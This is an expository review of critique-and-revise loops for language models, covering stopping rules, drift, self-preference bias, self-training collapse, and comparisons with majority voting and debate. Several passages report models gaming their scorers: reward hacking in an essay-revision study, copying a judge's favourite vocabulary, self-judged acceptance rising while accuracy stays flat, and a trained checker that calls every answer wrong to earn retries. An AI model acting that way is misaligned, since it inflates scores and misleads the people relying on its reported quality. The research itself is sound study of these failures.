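They repeated the experiment at temperature 0. Temperature controls the randomness in the choice of tokens, and at 0 the model should always choose the most probable one. At this setting, every abstract went through at least one round without any change, after 2.6 rounds on average. At the default setting, 94 per cent did, after an average of 4.66 rounds. Even at temperature 0, four of the 50 abstracts changed again in the tenth round, so "stopped changing" is slightly too strong. A fully deterministic model could not do that, because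 it would always revise the same text in the same way.

The prompt probably accounts for some of this stability. Its instructions were to write a better abstract without a separate critique, leave good sentences alone, and avoid unnecessary paraphrase. If a prompt required three criticisms per round, the text might never stop changing.

There is also little evidence on quality. Gemini 3.5 Flash compared the original, first revision and tenth revision for only ten of the abstracts, all from the temperature 0 runs. It rated the tenth revision best every time and gave it a perfect average score for clarity, conciseness and style. No human expert checked the results.

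A text is stable when the model would no longer change it, but it can still be wrong. If the boiler notice gives 14 January for a repair due on the 15th, a model without the repair schedule can revise the wording until it has no more changes to make, and the date will still be wrong. OLMo-3-7B's answers were perfectly stable at an accuracy of 40 per cent. *Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (2025) similarly found that models answering multiple-choice questions seldom changed a wrong first choice to the right one in later rounds.

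### Deciding when to stop

A developer can test whether the loop is worth starting before choosing a stopping rule. Under the formula, accuracy rises in the first round if and only if the model starts below its ceiling. Running one round on a few hundred questions with known answers therefore shows whether accuracy is likely to rise or fall. Counting the wrong answers that round fixes and the right answers it breaks also gives a rough estimate of the ceiling.

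Deciding for each question whether to revise is harder. Zhang trained small classifiers to predict from the first answer whether revision would help. For Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, revising every answer lowered accuracy from 80.8 to 72.3 per cent, while revising only the answers selected by the classifier raised it to 86.0 per cent. For Qwen3-Coder-30B on causal reasoning, revising every answer raised accuracy from 56.1 to 83.7 per cent, but using the classifier lost the entire gain. Zhang describes these results as exploratory because the records are not sufficient to confirm that all the test questions were kept separate from training.

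The simplest stopping rule is a fixed number of rounds. With $a = 0.75$, eight rounds close 90 per cent of the distance to the ceiling. Llama3-8B's rates on GSM8K give $a = 0.47$, so three rounds are enough. A few rounds also seem to suit some creative work. In *Improving Collaborative Storytelling with a Multi-Agent Framework Based on Large Language Models* (2026), story scores rose only slowly after the third round between a writer and an editor. But any fixed number wastes rounds on easy tasks and stops too early on tasks that improve slowly.

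Wu and colleagues suggest stopping when two rounds in a row each change less than 2 per cent of the characters and alter the word count by less than 3 per cent, so the number of rounds depends on the text. This rule suits polishing, where small edits rarely matter, but it is risky for mathematics or code, where changing one digit or adding "not" can turn a wrong answer right.

Shrivastava (2026), in *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops*, tested a rule that stops revision once the meaning of the drafts settles, as measured by a program that turns each draft into a list of numbers. A writer and a critic, both run on an 8-billion-parameter model, answered 60 questions that required combining several passages. The rule used 38 per cent fewer tokens than always running six rounds, with no detectable loss of quality. However, returning the first draft used 86 per cent fewer and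 scored at least as well. The rule did not measure whether revision improved the answers.

If a verifier is available, the loop can stop when the verifier accepts a draft. This works well with a reliable test suite, but a false acceptance makes a wrong answer final. Some systems therefore require five acceptances in a row. If the verifier accepts a wrong draft with probability $\alpha$ each time, independently, it accepts the draft five times in a row with probability $\alpha^5$, which is about 8 per cent when $\alpha$ is 0.6. Liu and colleagues prove that if revision repairs a rejected wrong draft no more often than this, a loop that starts with a wrong answer ends with a right one at most half the time. This is because in every round, the wrong draft is at least as likely to become final as to be corrected.

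Giving up after repeated rejections can end a loop too soon. Liu and colleagues also tested a procedure that accepted after five passes and gave up after ten failures in a row. It solved two of the nine hard problems, compared with five for the loops that ignored the verdicts and kept going, mostly because it gave up too early.

The loop can also keep the best version so far, so that a bad revision wastes only computing power. Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026) used this approach in *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models*, where three models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, revised programs for 50 tasks over ten rounds. A program scored zero if it failed the tests; otherwise, its score depended on its speed and memory use. Most of the improvement came in the first three or four rounds, but every round used about the same amount of computing power.

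They then worked out when another round is worth running. The best score so far can never fall, and in their data, the higher it was, the less the next round tended to improve it. So if another round isn't worth running now, it won't be later. Under these conditions, the best policy is to stop as soon as the score reaches a threshold that is the same for every round. The threshold is higher when quality matters more or each round uses fewer resources. On 50 new tasks, this rule balanced quality against resources better than every fixed budget from one to six rounds, for all three models.

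Keeping the best version is harder without tests. In Shrivastava's experiment, choosing each question's highest-scoring round after the fact raised the average score from 0.670 to 0.785, on a scale from 0 to 1. Some of that gain is probably luck, because the same noisy judge's scores were used to pick the round and to measure the gain. When the loop used the judge after every round to decide whether to stop, it used more than twice as many tokens as running all six rounds, and its answers were no better. Keeping the highest-scoring version also depends on the score being a good guide to quality, and a loop can raise the score while making the text worse.

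## How repeated rounds can make answers worse

Extra rounds on a plateau only waste computing power, but in drift they move the text away from what the user wanted, often while the critic's score keeps rising. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system raises its score by exploiting the scorer's mistakes instead of doing the task better.

Suppose a loop keeps a revision whenever the critic rates it above the old version. The critic approves 80 per cent of the changes that improve the text and 20 per cent of those that harm it. The first draft is rough, so half of all proposed changes would help. Out of 100 proposals, the critic approves 40 good changes and 10 bad ones. Later the draft is good, and only 5 proposals in 100 would improve it. The critic now approves 4 good changes and 19 bad ones. It is as accurate as before, but most of the changes the loop keeps now make the text worse.

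A filter with the same critic would also pass some bad drafts, but each draft would be written from scratch. In a loop, the next round builds on any bad change the critic approves. The critique also shows the reviser what the critic rates highly. If the critic overrates solemn closing paragraphs, its critiques will keep recommending them, and the share of harmful changes it approves will probably rise above 20 per cent.

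Write the critic's score as $s(y) = u(y) + e(y)$, where $u$ is true quality and $e$ is the critic's error. One revision changes the score by

$$\Delta s = \Delta u + \Delta e,$$

so the score goes up while quality goes down whenever the error grows by more than the quality falls. A constant error is harmless. As Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out, a scorer that is too generous to every answer by the same amount still ranks the answers correctly. Trouble comes from errors that the reviser can increase by changing the text. In a production system that Wahi describes, a revised prompt raised the share of explanations that a judge passed from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent by copying the judge's favourite vocabulary. The system became no more precise at identifying defects. Because it reused the prompt, the trick could affect every later answer.

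### The essay experiment

The clearest demonstration of this problem in a critique-and-revise loop used older models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) took 23 college application essays written by people and had a model revise each one for five rounds. The same model acted as author and judge, with different instructions for each role. The judge wrote comments and gave marks out of 10 for grammar and punctuation, depth, detail and style, plus an overall mark.

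Pan and colleagues also hired 23 people with a background in the humanities to mark the essays on the same rubric. Three of them marked each version, and nobody saw two versions from the same run. An "offline" copy of the judge marked each version too, without seeing the earlier ones or influencing the revisions.

With GPT-3.5, the judge in the loop and the human readers gave the original essays similar marks. The judge's marks then climbed and levelled off, while the readers' marks fell in the last round. The offline judge's marks stayed close to the readers'. GPT-3.5 could therefore mark these essays roughly as people did, and its marks were inflated only when it took part in the loop. Grammar and punctuation were the only areas where the judge and the readers both saw steady improvement. In the other areas, the readers saw improvement stall after one round or reverse in the last few.

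Pan and colleagues let the author and the judge each see either one or three earlier rounds. The gap between judge and readers appeared when both saw the same number, and it was wider when both saw three. When one saw more than the other, the gap was no longer statistically significant. They argue that a shared history leads two copies of the same model to misread the rubric in the same way. With 23 essays in each condition, though, they could have missed a smaller gap.

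GPT-4 did better. Its judge was still too generous in the middle rounds, but the readers' marks were rising by the end.

One published run starts with a student's essay about leading a school choral speaking team. The first revision replaced the student's "I felt a shadow enveloping me" with "an overwhelming sense of disappointment". The original ends with a joke about reaching the top three. After the judge twice asked for deeper reflection, the author added two sentences after the joke to explain that the experience had taught the value of trust and collaboration. The judge raised its mark for depth from 7 to 9. In the next round the author returned the same text, and the judge lowered its mark for detail from 9 to 7.

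Nobody seems to have repeated this study with human readers and 2025 or 2026 models. The nearest recent test, *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026), studied selection and training instead of revision, and compared the judge's verdicts with hidden correct answers. In one experiment, the small model Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 problems and judged them itself. When it picked from all 16 programs instead of taking one, the share it considered correct rose from about 47 to 88 per cent, but the share that passed the hidden tests rose only from 27 to 29 per cent. Best-of-N selection can therefore exploit a judge's mistakes, as revision can.

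### Do models prefer their own writing?

A loop with one model in both roles has a further problem if the model overrates text like its own. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, measured this in six models over ten rounds of revision. The main task was translation into English from Yoruba, Javanese, Armenian and Igbo. A perfect translation scored 0, each minor error cost 1 point and each major error 5, down to a minimum of −25. If $\hat{\theta}_i$ is the model's score for its own translation $i$ and $\theta_i$ is the true score, the bias is the average difference:

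$$\text{Bias} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\hat{\theta}_i - \theta_i\right).$$

Most of the "true" scores came from a program that compares translations with a reference. For three models, a graduate student also scored 50 translations from Yoruba before the first revision and after the tenth.

| Model | Bias before revision | Bias after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.1 | 14.6 |
| Gemini | 9.6 | 17.6 |
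| GPT-3.5 | 19.6 | 21.9 |

After ten rounds, GPT-4 missed the equivalent of about three major errors per translation. The translations had become more fluent, as measured by another program, but no more accurate. For example, one Yoruba sentence is about four-month-old mice that used to be diabetic but no longer are. GPT-4 first translated it as "four rats without diabetes that have developed diabetes" and scored this −11, the same as the human score. Two revisions later, it wrote "four non-diabetic rats that have developed diabetes" and scored this a perfect 0, though the human score was still −11.

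Some of this growth would happen without any self-preference. The loop kept a revision only if the model's own score went up, which favours revisions that scored too high by chance, as in Shrivastava's experiment. Xu and colleagues saw the same effect without revision. When LLaMA2-7B picked the best of 32 translations by its own scores, its bias was 20.9, compared with 8.8 for a single translation.

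Hard questions can also make a judge appear to favour its own answers. A judge that got a question wrong may be unable to tell which of two answers is better, and will then often pick its own worse answer by chance. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, corrected for this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the judge picks that answer just as often, it is not favouring its own. They repeated four earlier studies this way and found that uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6 per cent of the measured self-preference. On a set of reading questions, Qwen2.5-7B picked its own worse answers 30 per cent of the time, but it picked other models' worse answers even more often. Gemma-2-9B still favoured its own by 23 points on a set of general requests, so the correction does not remove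 the effect everywhere.

Current models also rank their own work generously. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answered 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without being told who wrote them. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven models did. Random ranking can't explain this, because it would put a model's own answer in the middle on average, and the models with the best answers would then have ranked themselves lower than the others ranked them. All eight ranked themselves higher. The cause could still be that a model writes and judges by the same preferences. A model that thinks a medical answer should discuss dosage will write about dosage and then reward answers that do.

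The reason a loop makes answers worse matters mainly because it affects which fix will work. Switching to a different critic may help if the problem is the first critic's preferences, but it won't help much if the question is too hard for the new critic as well.

### Lost meaning and lost variety

The translation about diabetic rats became smoother without getting closer to the source. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, describes the same pattern in literary translation. Across nine models and seven language pairs, revision mainly improved fluency, style and terminology. It improved faithfulness to the original less, and less consistently, and it moved the text toward the reviser's way of writing. If many people revise with the same model, their texts will probably become more alike, even if each one reads better.

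The survey also reports an experiment called Mirror Loop, in which models from three companies criticised and rewrote their own answers for ten rounds with no outside information. The amount of new information per round fell by 55 per cent. A single outside check in the third round made the answers start changing again. The fall alone does not prove that anything was lost, because a good text also changes less and less as it settles. This happened with the conference abstracts that Wu and colleagues revised. The effect of the outside check is stronger evidence of a loss, since it shows that the models could still make progress and had stopped too soon.

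Loss of variety is easier to measure when a model trains on text that models have generated. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) cites theoretical work in which rare patterns disappear first. A simple case shows why. Suppose a new model learns only the frequencies in 1,000 texts from the old one. A pattern that appears in one text per hundred is almost certain to be among them. A pattern that appears in one text per thousand is missing with probability

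$$(1 - 0.001)^{1000} \approx 0.37.$$

If an answer is missing from the data used to train a new model, that model gives it a probability of zero, and no later generation of models can recover it without fresh data. Revising a single answer does not change the model's weights, so this loss begins only when revised answers become training data.

### When a model trains on its own judgments

Training makes a judge's mistakes permanent. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, tested this with a model's majority vote, which stands in for a critic's verdict. Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote 32 answers to each mathematics problem, and each answer $y$ earned the reward

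$$r(y) = \mathbb{1}\left[a(y) = a_{\text{majority}}\right].$$

If 20 of 32 answers to a problem give 12 as the result and the rest give 15, training rewards the 20 whether or not 12 is right. This works well early in training, because the majority is right more often than a single answer. On new competition problems, the model's accuracy roughly doubled at its peak. With two of the three training sets, it did about as well as a model trained on the correct answers.

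The third set, DAPO, has 17,398 problems and is harder. Accuracy rose for the first 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed, while the reward suddenly jumped. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same stock answer to almost every problem. This strategy maximizes the reward, because all 32 answers get full marks if they agree.

Repeated rounds can also cause a failure that is harder to notice than a stock answer, because the model accepts more of its own answers without becoming more accurate. Zhou had the model Qwen3-4B answer school mathematics problems, judge its own answers and train on pairs of accepted and rejected ones. After two rounds, the share of answers it accepted had risen from 72 to 94 per cent, while its true accuracy stayed at about 20 per cent. The wrong answers had become tidier and, on average, shorter, but the arithmetic was still wrong.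 When Zhou used the same training method but rewarded correct answers instead, the judge's acceptance rate did not inflate.

Accuracy was that low because Zhou had stopped the model from reasoning before it answered. This was deliberate, since a judge can only overrate a model that makes mistakes. If $A$ is the share of right answers, and $\tau$ and $f$ are again the judge's acceptance rates for right and wrong ones, the judge overstates accuracy by

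$$\big(\tau A + f(1-A)\big) - A \;\le\; 1 - A.$$

With reasoning switched on, the model started at 84 per cent accuracy, so the gap could be at most 16 points. Zhou measured a gap of 8.6 points. The risk is greatest on tasks a model usually gets wrong.

Chen and colleagues sort these failures into four modes. In a self-confirming loop, the writer and the judge share the same errors, as in Zhou's experiment. In collapse, a model trained on its own output degenerates. In diversity collapse, which affects systems that also invent their own practice problems, the problems narrow to the few types that earn a reward. In frame lock-in, a loop keeps improving its results on a goal that is no longer worth pursuing.

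According to Chen and colleagues, frame lock-in is the only problem that cannot be detected from inside the loop. That seems too optimistic about self-confirming loops, since the only number the loop produced in Zhou's experiment was the acceptance rate, and it went up. On collapse, Chen and colleagues conclude that systems that learn only from themselves degrade, but that real systems can bring in outside information. Nobody has established how much outside information is enough to prevent collapse.

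### Testing the remedies

The most common advice is to use a judge from another model family. Zhou tested this by giving answers from before and after training to judges that weren't used in training.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the model itself | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
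| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma must all accept | 44% | 55% |

The Llama judge was harder to fool than the model itself, but training against one judge made the answers more convincing to all of them, so every judge accepted more wrong answers than before. When Zhou used the three-model panel as the reward during training, the panel ended up accepting 73 per cent of wrong answers. Judges from different companies are also less independent than they seem. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reviews evidence that models favour answers from their own family and from other models that behave similarly.

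A larger judge helps somewhat. In the translation experiment by Xu and colleagues, the largest LLaMA2 model's bias stopped growing after the fifth round, while the two smaller models' bias kept growing. But Zhou's 14-billion-parameter judge still accepted three-quarters of the wrong answers.

The evidence for giving the judge a fresh context is promising but limited. In the essay experiment, the offline judge saw only the current version and agreed well with the human readers, but its marks didn't influence the revisions. If the author had been revising to raise that judge's marks, it could have exploited that judge's mistakes too.

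The critic should probably not be told that it wrote the draft. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models choose 20 story ideas from a fixed list, then mark their own and one another's selections out of 7. Without labels, the models showed no reliable overall preference for their own selections once the analysis adjusted for the selections' quality and the judges' strictness and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same marks. But selections labelled "your own selection" averaged about 4.9, and those labelled "another language model" about 4.5, regardless of who had made them. The lower mark is not necessarily more accurate. Ansari and colleagues found that revealing the models' actual names slightly reduced self-preference, so the wording of the label may matter.

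Reminding the model of the original request in every round does not prevent drift. Xu and colleagues supplied the source text each time, and bias still grew. Pan and colleagues gave the rubric to both the author and the judge. Neither study compared loops with and without the reminder, so it may still help, for instance by keeping a requirement from dropping out of a long conversation.

Checks work best when they bring in new information. Xu and colleagues replaced self-critique with a program that compared each translation with a reference and reported the place, type and severity of each error, without giving the correction. Quality rose steadily over five rounds for all three models tested. In one translation, GPT-4 changed diabetic rats to "4-month-old mice that are non-diabetic that were diabetic", and the human score improved from −11 to −1. As with the grading checklists in RefineBench,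 though, the feedback drew on the right answer.

Zhou found a way to check answers without an answer key. Telling Qwen3-4B to recompute each answer before judging had little effect, and it still accepted 72 per cent of the wrong ones. When Zhou required it to write down its own answer before comparing the two, it accepted 1.2 per cent. This is probably because a judge that is shown a finished answer tends to produce reasons to agree with it.

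This result is less surprising than it sounds because the judge was allowed to reason, and could solve 93 per cent of the problems without seeing the answer, whereas the writer had to answer without reasoning. A user with access to such a judge could ask it the question directly. The method is more useful for catching bad answers in training, and only if the judge is good at the task. On the programming problems, writing a solution first reduced an 8-billion-parameter judge's overstatement from 38 to 23 points, but increased a 1.7-billion-parameter judge's from 59 to 64. The method also requires answers that a program can compare, which rules out essays.

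A held-out evaluation, meaning a test kept out of the loop, reveals drift but does not stop it. Without the hidden answers, Zhou's model would have appeared 94 per cent accurate. Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1 per cent of the DAPO problems with their correct answers, and stopped training when accuracy on those peaked. Stopping there gave close to the best result on every other test. They also avoided the collapse during training by taking the majority answers from a fixed copy of the original model, or by training only on the easiest third of the problems.

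Held-out tests become less reliable if developers use them too often. Each time a developer picks the version with the best held-out score, the test influences the system a little more, and the system can come to exploit the test's mistakes too. Essays have no answer key, so a held-out test for them requires human readers who take no part in the loop, whom Pan and colleagues paid 25 dollars an hour.

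## Revising compared with sampling again at equal cost

A critique-and-revise loop writes several texts for every answer it returns. Three rounds of Self-Refine take seven model calls: one draft, three critiques and three revisions. If the last version is better than the first, the improvement may come from the critiques or from the extra tokens, since a majority vote over seven independent drafts would often beat a single draft too. A loop is therefore worth running only if it beats other uses of the same tokens.

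### When to revise and when to start again

Suppose the current draft is wrong. A fresh draft costs $c$ tokens and is right with probability $p$. A critique and a revision together cost $d$ tokens and repair the current draft with probability $r$. Revising is the better next step when

$$\frac{r}{d} > \frac{p}{c},$$

that is, when each token spent on revising buys a larger chance of a right answer.

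For a short sum, a draft might take 300 tokens and be right 30 per cent of the time, while a critique and revision take 600 tokens and repair a wrong draft 20 per cent of the time. If these chances stay constant and a perfect checker stops the process at the first correct answer, sampling again takes $300/0.3 = 1{,}000$ tokens on average and revising takes $600/0.2 = 3{,}000$. For a long proof, a draft might take 10,000 tokens and be right 1 per cent of the time, while a critique and revision take 20,000 tokens and repair a wrong draft 10 per cent of the time. Sampling again then takes a million tokens on average, and revising takes 200,000.

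In practice, $p$ and $r$ change as attempts fail. A wrong draft is evidence that the question is hard, which lowers $p$. A failed revision is evidence that the model can't find or fix this fault, which lowers $r$. It can therefore make sense to revise a few times and then start again with a new draft.

Most systems also revise without confirmation that the current draft is wrong, so a revision may spoil a correct one. In the plateau example, revision fixes 20 per cent of wrong drafts and spoils 5 per cent of correct ones. At those rates, revising lowers accuracy when more than 80 per cent of drafts are already correct.

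Sampling another independent draft leaves the earlier ones unchanged, but without a checker the new draft only adds one more vote. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, prove that a large enough vote almost always returns the right answer if that is the model's single most common answer, even if it appears in far fewer than half the drafts. If a wrong answer is more common, extra votes only make it more likely to win, whereas revision can change which answer is most common.

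### Small models at equal token cost

Mirzaei ran the comparison on three Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, using 150 questions from each of two mathematics benchmarks, and counted every token a method generated, including critiques. For each question, Mirzaei also drew 16 independent answers and calculated how accurate a majority vote would be for any number of tokens up to the total for all 16. Mirzaei could then compare each method with a vote that used the same number of tokens.

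None of the 36 comparisons showed a method reliably beating the vote, and ten showed one doing reliably worse. "Reliably" here allows for the several methods tested on each model and benchmark. Under a stricter correction for all 36 comparisons at once, two of the ten remain. The results for Self-Refine were:

| Model and test | One answer | Self-Refine | Majority vote at Self-Refine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
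| 1.5B, GSM8K | 72.0% | 72.0% | 78.3% |
| 1.5B, MATH-500 | 47.3% | 47.3% | 53.6% |
| 3B, GSM8K | 83.3% | 83.3% | 88.1% |
| 3B, MATH-500 | 61.3% | 58.7% | 63.7% |
| 7B, GSM8K | 88.7% | 88.7% | 92.3% |
| 7B, MATH-500 | 66.7% | 66.7% | 73.0% |

In five of the six rows, Self-Refine used about five or six times as many tokens as a single answer and ended with exactly the same accuracy. Either the revisions rarely changed an answer, or they made as many right answers wrong as wrong answers right. At 7 billion parameters, Self-Refine trailed the vote by 3.6 and 6.3 points.

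Mirzaei also tested Reflexion, in which the model judges its answer and tries again only if it finds the answer wrong. The smallest model approved every answer it gave, although more than half of its answers on MATH-500 were wrong. Reflexion therefore never retried, and it looked efficient because it produced only one answer. When Mirzaei forced the retries, Reflexion scored below the vote in every setting, by 10.1 points for the 7-billion-parameter model on MATH-500.

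Part of the gap on MATH-500 comes from a limit of 1,024 tokens per text, which cut off long solutions before they reached an answer. This hurts a single sequence of revisions more than a vote, which needs only some drafts to finish. On the questions where every method produced an answer, Self-Refine's deficit for the largest model shrank from 6.3 to 4.5 points and was no longer reliable. In other respects the test favoured the loop. It didn't count the compute used to reread drafts and critiques, or the extra waiting time when revisions run one after another rather than in parallel, as independent drafts can.

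The models were small and were not trained in self-correction, and every question had an answer that a program could count. The results therefore provide little evidence about larger models or essay writing.

### Why reasoning models repeat themselves

Larger models that reason at length before answering show a similar pattern. In *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) tested models including Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-14B on the 30 problems of the 2025 AIME. Taking a majority vote over up to eight independent answers worked better than having the model answer up to eight times in a row with its earlier answers in view. In the sequential runs, the bare request "Please re-answer" worked better than asking the model to find problems in its answer and improve it.

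Gu and colleagues then tested three explanations. The first was that the vote itself gave the advantage, but neither voting over the sequential answers nor using a perfect selector closed the gap. The second was that the longer prompt confused the model, but adding 32,000 tokens of unrelated code left Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy on programming problems at about 63 per cent. The results supported the third explanation, copying, because models that could see earlier answers reasoned much less and produced answers more like the earlier ones. In one run, Qwen3-14B gave 147 as both its seventh and eighth answers, with almost the same faulty argument, when the right answer was 735.

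Copying lowers $r$, the chance of a repair, but it also makes each revision use less compute. Gu and colleagues compared revision with sampling again at an equal number of answers, not an equal number of tokens, so their results explain why revision is weak but don't measure what it achieves per token.

Better feedback reduced revision's disadvantage. In programming, Gu and colleagues gave the models the error messages from every test, including the hidden tests that determined the final grade. With this feedback, revision matched independent sampling for Gemini 2.5 Flash and a 14-billion-parameter model, but not for a 7-billion-parameter one. A developer would rarely have such complete tests.

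### What training changes

Training can reverse the result for small models. In *PAG*, Jiang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) trained models to check each answer and revise it only if the check found it wrong. The training rewarded right answers and correct verdicts separately. One of the models was Qwen2.5-1.5B, the smallest model for which revising was less accurate than voting in Mirzaei's experiment. Before training, it marked 4 per cent of its wrong answers on MATH-500 as wrong. After training, it marked 66 per cent, and revising raised its accuracy from 62.2 to 65.2 per cent.

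Jiang and colleagues found that a vote over eight answers, each checked once and possibly revised, beat a vote over 64 plain answers. They describe this as a fourfold gain in efficiency, comparing 16 texts (eight drafts and eight revisions) with the 64 answers. Including the eight checks brings the total to as many as 24 texts, which is still far fewer than 64, although the comparison does not count tokens.

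Matching a three-point gain can take that many extra votes because additional votes soon add little. In Mirzaei's experiment with the untrained version of this model, going from one to eight drafts on MATH-500 added nearly 11 points, and going from eight to 16 added one. Once the vote has settled on the model's most common answer, more drafts rarely change it.

PAG needs training problems with known answers. It also depends on rewarding the check only for its own accuracy. In a version where later rewards also counted towards the check, the model learned to call every answer wrong, because that gave it another attempt.

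### One critic used both ways

The most direct comparison of revising with filtering uses the same critic for both. In *Critic-CoT*, Zheng, Lou and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3-70B to check a solution step by step and mark the first faulty step. In refinement, the model rewrote the solution from that step onwards and repeated this until it found no fault. In filtering, it wrote 96 solutions, discarded those in which it marked a fault, and took a majority vote over the rest.

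| Test | One answer | Refinement | Vote over 96 | Filter, then vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 91.7% | 93.3% | 94.8% | 95.4% |
| MATH500 | 57.6% | 57.8% | 64.6% | 66.6% |
| AGIEval (exam questions) | 59.8% | 63.7% | 61.0% | 61.2% |
| StrategyQA (multi-step general knowledge) | 78.0% | 80.1% | 78.3% | 79.7% |

Filtering scored higher than revision on both mathematics benchmarks, by almost 9 points on MATH500. Most of that lead came from the vote, since adding the critic raised the vote's score by only 2 points.

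The critic's mistakes help explain why refinement gained so little on MATH500. About a third of the solutions it marked as faulty were correct, and it missed about a quarter of the incorrect ones. When a filter discards a correct solution, the other drafts may still contain the right answer. The refinement loop has only one draft, so the same mistake causes a correct solution to be rewritten.

On AGIEval and StrategyQA, which were unlike the training problems, refinement did better than filtering. Voting over 96 answers added little on either test, probably because the model was repeatedly making the same mistakes, which voting can't correct.

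The two methods used different amounts of compute. Filtering always generated 96 solutions and 96 critiques, whereas refinement could stop after one of each and was limited to 64 revisions. Refinement's lead on the last two tests is therefore more impressive than it looks, and its deficit in mathematics is harder to judge.

### Choosing as the work goes on

A system can also combine the two methods. *Adaptive Replay Refinement* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) starts with four drafts and revises each one until a revision leaves the solution unchanged. Revising again would then change nothing, because the revision step has no randomness and sees only the question and the current solution. The system keeps that answer as a vote and starts a new draft in its place.

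Bilal and colleagues gave this adaptive method and plain majority voting the same amount of computation, including the computation needed to read text. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the two tied on three of five mathematics benchmarks, and voting scored up to 7.3 points higher on the other two. The adaptive method collected about a sixth as many votes because revisions used so much of its computation.

Revising was faster than voting in one test, typically taking 78.5 seconds per question against 176.5. But Bilal and colleagues generated the drafts for voting in a few parallel streams, and with more hardware, all the drafts could run at once. When they gave both methods the same time limit on MATH500, accuracy was equal and voting used less than half as much computation.

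Their most useful measurement is net repair, which is the number of repairs minus the number of regressions, divided by the number of revisions. It predicted fairly well which method would win across combinations of models and benchmarks, with a correlation of 0.76. The adaptive method led by 1.3 points on average where net repair was above 0.25%, while voting led by 8.7 points where it was negative.

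Positive results also need checking. With the model Gemma-4, the adaptive method led by 7.0 and 14.5 points in two settings, mainly because revision put the answer in the required format. Only about 40 per cent of first drafts used that format, compared with at least 98 per cent after revision.

### Debate between copies of a model

In a multi-agent debate, several copies of a model answer a question, then read one another's answers and revise their own for one or more rounds. A majority vote over the final answers decides the result. Debate combines revision with voting, so a gain over a single answer could come from either.

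Choi and colleagues separated the effect of voting from the effect of debate by taking a vote over the first answers, before any debate. They tested nine versions of debate on seven benchmarks, using five copies of each model.

| Model | One answer | Best version of debate | Vote over the first five answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 73.8% | 76.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.0% | 69.9% | 72.4% |

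The vote did better on average for both models, and it was also cheaper, since it skipped the debate.

Choi and colleagues explain this with a mathematical model of debate, which works like an urn of coloured balls. Each copy has an urn, and each colour stands for a possible answer. The copy answers by drawing a ball at random, then adds one ball for every answer it reads, including its own. Suppose an urn holds $S$ balls, a fraction $p$ of them in the right colour, and the copy reads $n$ answers that are right with average probability $p$. The expected fraction of right balls afterwards is

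$$\frac{Sp + np}{S + n} = p.$$

If six of the ten balls are right and there are five answers to read, three of those answers are right on average. Adding them gives nine right balls out of 15, which is still 60 per cent. A particular debate may move towards or away from the right answer, but the average change is zero. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale.

A vote can become less accurate even if the copies' average accuracy stays the same, because copies that have read one another's answers tend to make the same mistakes, and the vote cancels fewer of them. On simple arithmetic, a vote over the first answers of Qwen2.5-7B was right 99 per cent of the time. In debates where every copy read all the others' answers, this fell to 76 per cent after two rounds and 67 per cent after five.

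The theorem assumes that copies count answers and ignore the arguments for them. If good arguments persuade more often than bad ones, the average should rise. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) proves this for copies that weight answers by confidence, provided that confidence correlates with correctness. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) argues that training can have a similar effect by improving each copy's private critique of what it reads. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) presents Choi and colleagues' result alongside a rival theory that gives conditions under which debate beats the vote. Neither theory can establish how often real debates meet those conditions.

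The largest of these tests, in *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026), used 23 open models and found almost no difference between a three-round debate among three copies of a model and a vote over nine independent answers. Averaged over four tasks, debate scored 84.4 per cent and the vote 84.8, against 80.4 for a single answer. The two methods generated about the same number of tokens, but debate processed 3.4 times as many overall because the copies repeatedly read one another's answers. Nearly all the benefit of debate came from the first exchange.

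Mixing different models did not help either. Debates between three different models scored about one point lower than a vote over independent answers from the same three. Ferreira and colleagues also found that long debates exceeded some models' context windows. Fixing this removed a deficit of 1.8 points, so earlier studies that missed the problem may have underrated debate.

Debate sometimes beats voting. In *MADIAVE* (2025), GPT-4o identified product attributes that listings did not state outright. With ten calls for each method, debate was right 87.9 per cent of the time and voting 86.7 per cent. *When Debate Helps* (2026) found that the gain from debate depends on whether right answers are already among the first proposals. This may explain such differences, and it would make debate mainly a way of choosing between answers.

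### When there is nothing to count

Majority voting works only when independent answers can match. Two good essays may not share a single sentence, and two sound bridge designs can have little in common. Two proofs of a theorem end with the same statement even if only one is valid, so comparing their conclusions doesn't show which proof to accept. Mirzaei points out that majority voting is the strongest competitor to revision in mathematics with short answers, but that it can't be used for prose.

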